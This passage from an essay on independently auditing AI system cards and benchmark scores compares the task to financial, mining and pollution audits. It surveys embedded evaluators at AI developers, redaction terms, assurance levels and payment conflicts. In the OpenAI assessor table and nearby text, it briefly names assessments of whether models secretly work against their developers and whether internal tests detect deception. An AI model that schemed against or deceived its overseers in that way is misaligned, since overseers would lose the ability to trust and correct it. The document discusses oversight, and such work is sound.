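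Investors may not learn much from the signature itself. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found in a 2007 paper that share prices barely reacted when executives of large companies first certified their accounts in 2002. But executives who have to sign usually ask the managers below them to sign too, so the people who know the numbers also have to consider whether they are right. Signing also makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance. GM's executives escaped the "Level 4" claims over Cruise because nothing linked them to the data, and a signed system card would link the signer to the data in it.

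Most chief executives can't judge a virology test or a gold deposit themselves. The SEC's mining rules deal with this by requiring a "qualified person" to support any estimate of mineral resources. This person must have at least five years of relevant experience and belong to a recognized professional body that can discipline its members. For an important mine, the company files a technical summary signed by the qualified person or that person's firm. The qualified person can be an employee, as long as the company discloses this.

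Canada adopted a similar rule after the Bre-X scandal. Bre-X claimed to have found an enormous gold deposit in Indonesia, but someone had been adding gold to the samples. In 1997, a prospective partner drilled next to Bre-X's holes and found almost no gold.

A system card could likewise name a virologist who takes responsibility for the virology results and a testing specialist who does so for the coding scores. Their signatures would provide less assurance than a geologist's, because no professional body can expel someone for running a benchmark badly. The card should at least state their experience and whether they own shares in the developer.

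### Recounting and rerunning

An auditor examines a sample of sales rather than every one, asks some customers to confirm what they owe, and tests whether the controls work. It then gives "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

Sampling would work for benchmark logs too. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 400 of 500 tasks, and an outsider regrades a random 60 of those 400 passes. If 20 of the 400 were failures, the outsider has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only two were failures, the chance drops to 28%, but two mistakes change the score by just 0.4 percentage points. The outsider could also sample the 100 reported failures to check for solved tasks that were marked wrong.

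Regrading shows whether the developer counted correctly, but the outsider has to rerun the tasks to learn whether anyone else would get the same result. A model rarely performs identically twice. Suppose it solved 80 of 100 sampled tasks in the developer's run and 74 in the rerun, failing ten it had passed and passing four it had failed. The six-point drop has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

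Rerunning automated benchmarks in full would be better than sampling them. Even at Fable 5.2's maximum effort, one attempt at each of 500 tasks costs about $13,300, far less than a financial audit. Sampling makes more sense for tests that need expert graders or run for days.

The outsider also has to confirm that it tested the model customers get. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files at the time of the test, and the outsider could compare it with the released version's fingerprint.

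### How well does financial audit work?

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting and other work as for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years.

In 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate was 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates probably overstate how common deficient audits are, because inspectors mostly pick riskier audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

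Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies that report to the SEC, including auditors in countries that didn't allow PCAOB inspections. Auditors who faced inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether those clients would survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

The evidence on auditing internal controls is more mixed. At larger listed companies, the auditor must give an opinion on the controls as well as the accounts. In a 2010 paper, Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and below the size threshold for the control rules. The companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, but the cost of complying reduced their market value. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that were exempt from the control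 audit between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees but cost them $719 million in lower earnings, because some didn't fix problems that an auditor would probably have found.

Managers often don't report weak financial controls on their own. Sarah Rice and David Weber found in 2012 that only a minority of companies whose misstated accounts came from weak controls had disclosed the weakness at the time. Even so, the SEC proposed in 2026 to exempt more companies from the audit of controls.

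A similar exemption for small AI developers would be sensible, since the costs Iliev describes fall hardest on small firms. At the largest developers, auditing the controls may be more useful than auditing individual scores. Anthropic's latest models came out ten weeks apart, so an audit of one model's scores soon goes out of date, but how a company logs and grades its tests probably changes more slowly.

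Anthropic will soon be subject to the financial version of this check. A newly listed company doesn't have to include its managers' or auditor's assessment of its controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic will be the one for 2027.

### Correcting a published score

When a company discovers a material error in accounts it has already published, it must restate them. If the error is serious enough that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, the company must announce this within four business days of reaching that conclusion, and then publish corrected accounts. If the error is too small to have misled anyone but would matter if it built up, the company can revise the old figures the next time it publishes them. After a restatement, listed companies must also recover bonuses that executives received because of the misstated figures, even if the executives did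 nothing wrong.

Restatements cover only errors. If a company reasonably expected a customer to pay and the customer later went bankrupt, the company leaves the old accounts unchanged and records the loss in the new ones.

This distinction is useful for benchmarks, where a score can be faulty in several ways. If the developer miscounted, it should replace the score. If reviewers later find broken tasks in the benchmark, the developer counted correctly, but the score doesn't measure what readers thought it did. If the developer kept the logs, it can recalculate the score without running the model again. Suppose the model solved 400 of 500 tasks, and an audit finds 82 broken tasks, 30 of which the model had passed. The model solved 370 of the other 418 tasks, so the corrected score is 88.5% instead of 80%.

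Contamination is harder to correct, because no one can calculate what the model would have scored if the test answers had not been in its training data. The developer should leave the score in place, add a dated warning, and stop using the score as evidence of the model's ability.

Developers do correct their cards. OpenAI keeps a change log for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic corrected its claim about which setting worked best for Fable 5 in a simulated business. But a correction on page 150 of a card won't reach someone who saw the original number in a launch post, so it should appear everywhere the developer published the score. The old version should also stay available. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report after METR's criticism, METR published an updated review but kept the original review online and recommended that people read the original.

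### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to get only a brief look at a model. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, which it said would require more hard tasks.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

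By mid-October, six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

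The deeper access soon revealed something outsiders couldn't have found. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

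A doubling is one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, so the difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers less reason for concern than the private report did.

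METR also independently recalculated how much the growth of an Anthropic index of many benchmark scores has sped up. It found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These results are more informative than a pass or fail because they show readers how much the answer depends on the method. However, METR mostly tested the analysis, not the scores that went into the index.

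Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

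### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary by organization.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
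| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings on that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception | One report, on released models only |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Under an unusual restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unflattering.

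Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and which ones OpenAI turned down. It can't publish results on the internal models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

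OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Transluce comes closest to checking what a system card reports, because it will examine the quality of the tests behind some alignment results. None of the assignments at either company includes rerunning the coding or mathematics benchmarks on a launch page, although those scores are easier to check than a risk assessment.

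### Assurance levels and the Illinois law

Readers also need to know how thorough a check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organization. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

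Auditors would get access to training processes, governance records and staff, with more access at higher levels. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. The auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims, which would include a published safeguard score but probably not an ordinary coding score.

A card could put a simpler version of the levels next to each number, using short labels such as "developer's count", "recounted from logs by an outsider" and "rerun by an outsider". Readers could then see whether an outsider had checked the number, and how.

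Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a strong objection to auditing a verdict such as "low risk", but a much weaker one to auditing a claim that a model solved 400 of 500 tasks, which an outsider can confirm or refute now.

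Everything described so far is voluntary. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor who confirms that a developer followed its own safety framework would check a benchmark score only if the framework included a commitment about that benchmark. The law's value to readers of system cards will depend on whether auditors get the test logs and how much of their findings becomes public.

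### Should outsiders run every benchmark?

A more ambitious proposal would have independent organizations run every benchmark a developer reports at a release. The developer would give the tester access to a nearly final model at least a week before launch and say which tests it wanted. The tester would run them using one standard method and, if the developer asked, also using the developer's own tools. It would publish both sets of results on launch day. Different testers could specialize in coding, biology or cybersecurity. They could also run one developer's private tests on its rivals' models without revealing the questions.

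Independent testing would solve many of the problems with harnesses and repeated attempts, because the developer would no longer produce the number. Car safety offers an encouraging precedent. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars in Europe since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that no car could earn its top rating, but Volvo soon earned it, and others then had to compete. Large customers could create the same pressure on AI developers by refusing to sign contracts without independent scores.

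One weakness of the proposal is that the developer picks the tests. It could try forty benchmarks privately and then order official runs of its best twelve. The tester could prevent this by requiring every developer to take a fixed core set of tests. Developers might also train their models for the tester's standard method once they knew it, much as some carmakers have designed cars for particular crash tests.

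Outsiders already run some tests before launch. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI says that since GPT-4, outside teams have done open-ended testing with their own methods, in addition to OpenAI's own evaluations. Open-ended testing is good for finding surprises but poor for comparing models, so a standard set of reruns should supplement it.

### Who pays the auditor?

Listed companies pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit it, directors who are independent of management choose the audit firm, the law bars the firm from selling many kinds of consulting to the same client, and the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years.

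The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some plants were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the readings, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment made several changes together, so the change in payment alone may not explain the result, but all of the changes would be easy to copy for benchmarks.

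METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for the embedded work, though the companies cover computing costs. Taking no payment protects their independence, but charities may struggle to grow fast enough to check every release. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Accenture is a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have reasons to stay on good terms with a major developer.

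Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a developer they assess. A developer's interest in buying an evaluator can also create a conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

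Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding. A central fund that assigned testers to developers, as in Gujarat, would be better than letting each developer choose its own.

### Secrecy and time

Developers have good reasons to limit what information evaluators take with them. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses.

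Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises. Secrecy is also a smaller obstacle for benchmark scores than for METR's study of research speed. The developer has already published the score, so an outsider can report "we recounted 500 logs and got 398 instead of 400" without revealing how the model was trained. When an evaluator does need confidential evidence, a neutral third party should settle disputes over redactions. At present the developer decides whether a fact is too sensitive to publish, even when that fact makes the developer look bad.

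Lack of time is the tightest constraint on evaluators. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for the earlier o1. Evaluators may also have to wait to publish, since *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what they find first. That delay is reasonable when they find a way around a weapons filter, because attackers could use it at once, but it is unnecessary for a miscounted score.

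Financial reporting uses two levels of checking to meet its deadlines. An auditor gives quarterly accounts only a limited review, mostly by asking questions and looking for unusual changes, and does a full audit of the annual accounts, which large companies file within 60 days of year-end. A developer could arrange two similar checks for a release. An outsider would recalculate the headline scores from the logs before launch, which takes a day or two, and rerun the tests in the following month. The card would mark each score as unaudited until its test has been rerun.

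Dangerous-capability tests shouldn't get this extra time if the developer relies on them to decide that a release is safe. A customer misled by an inflated coding score can switch models a month later, but no one can take back instructions for making a virus once a model has given them out.
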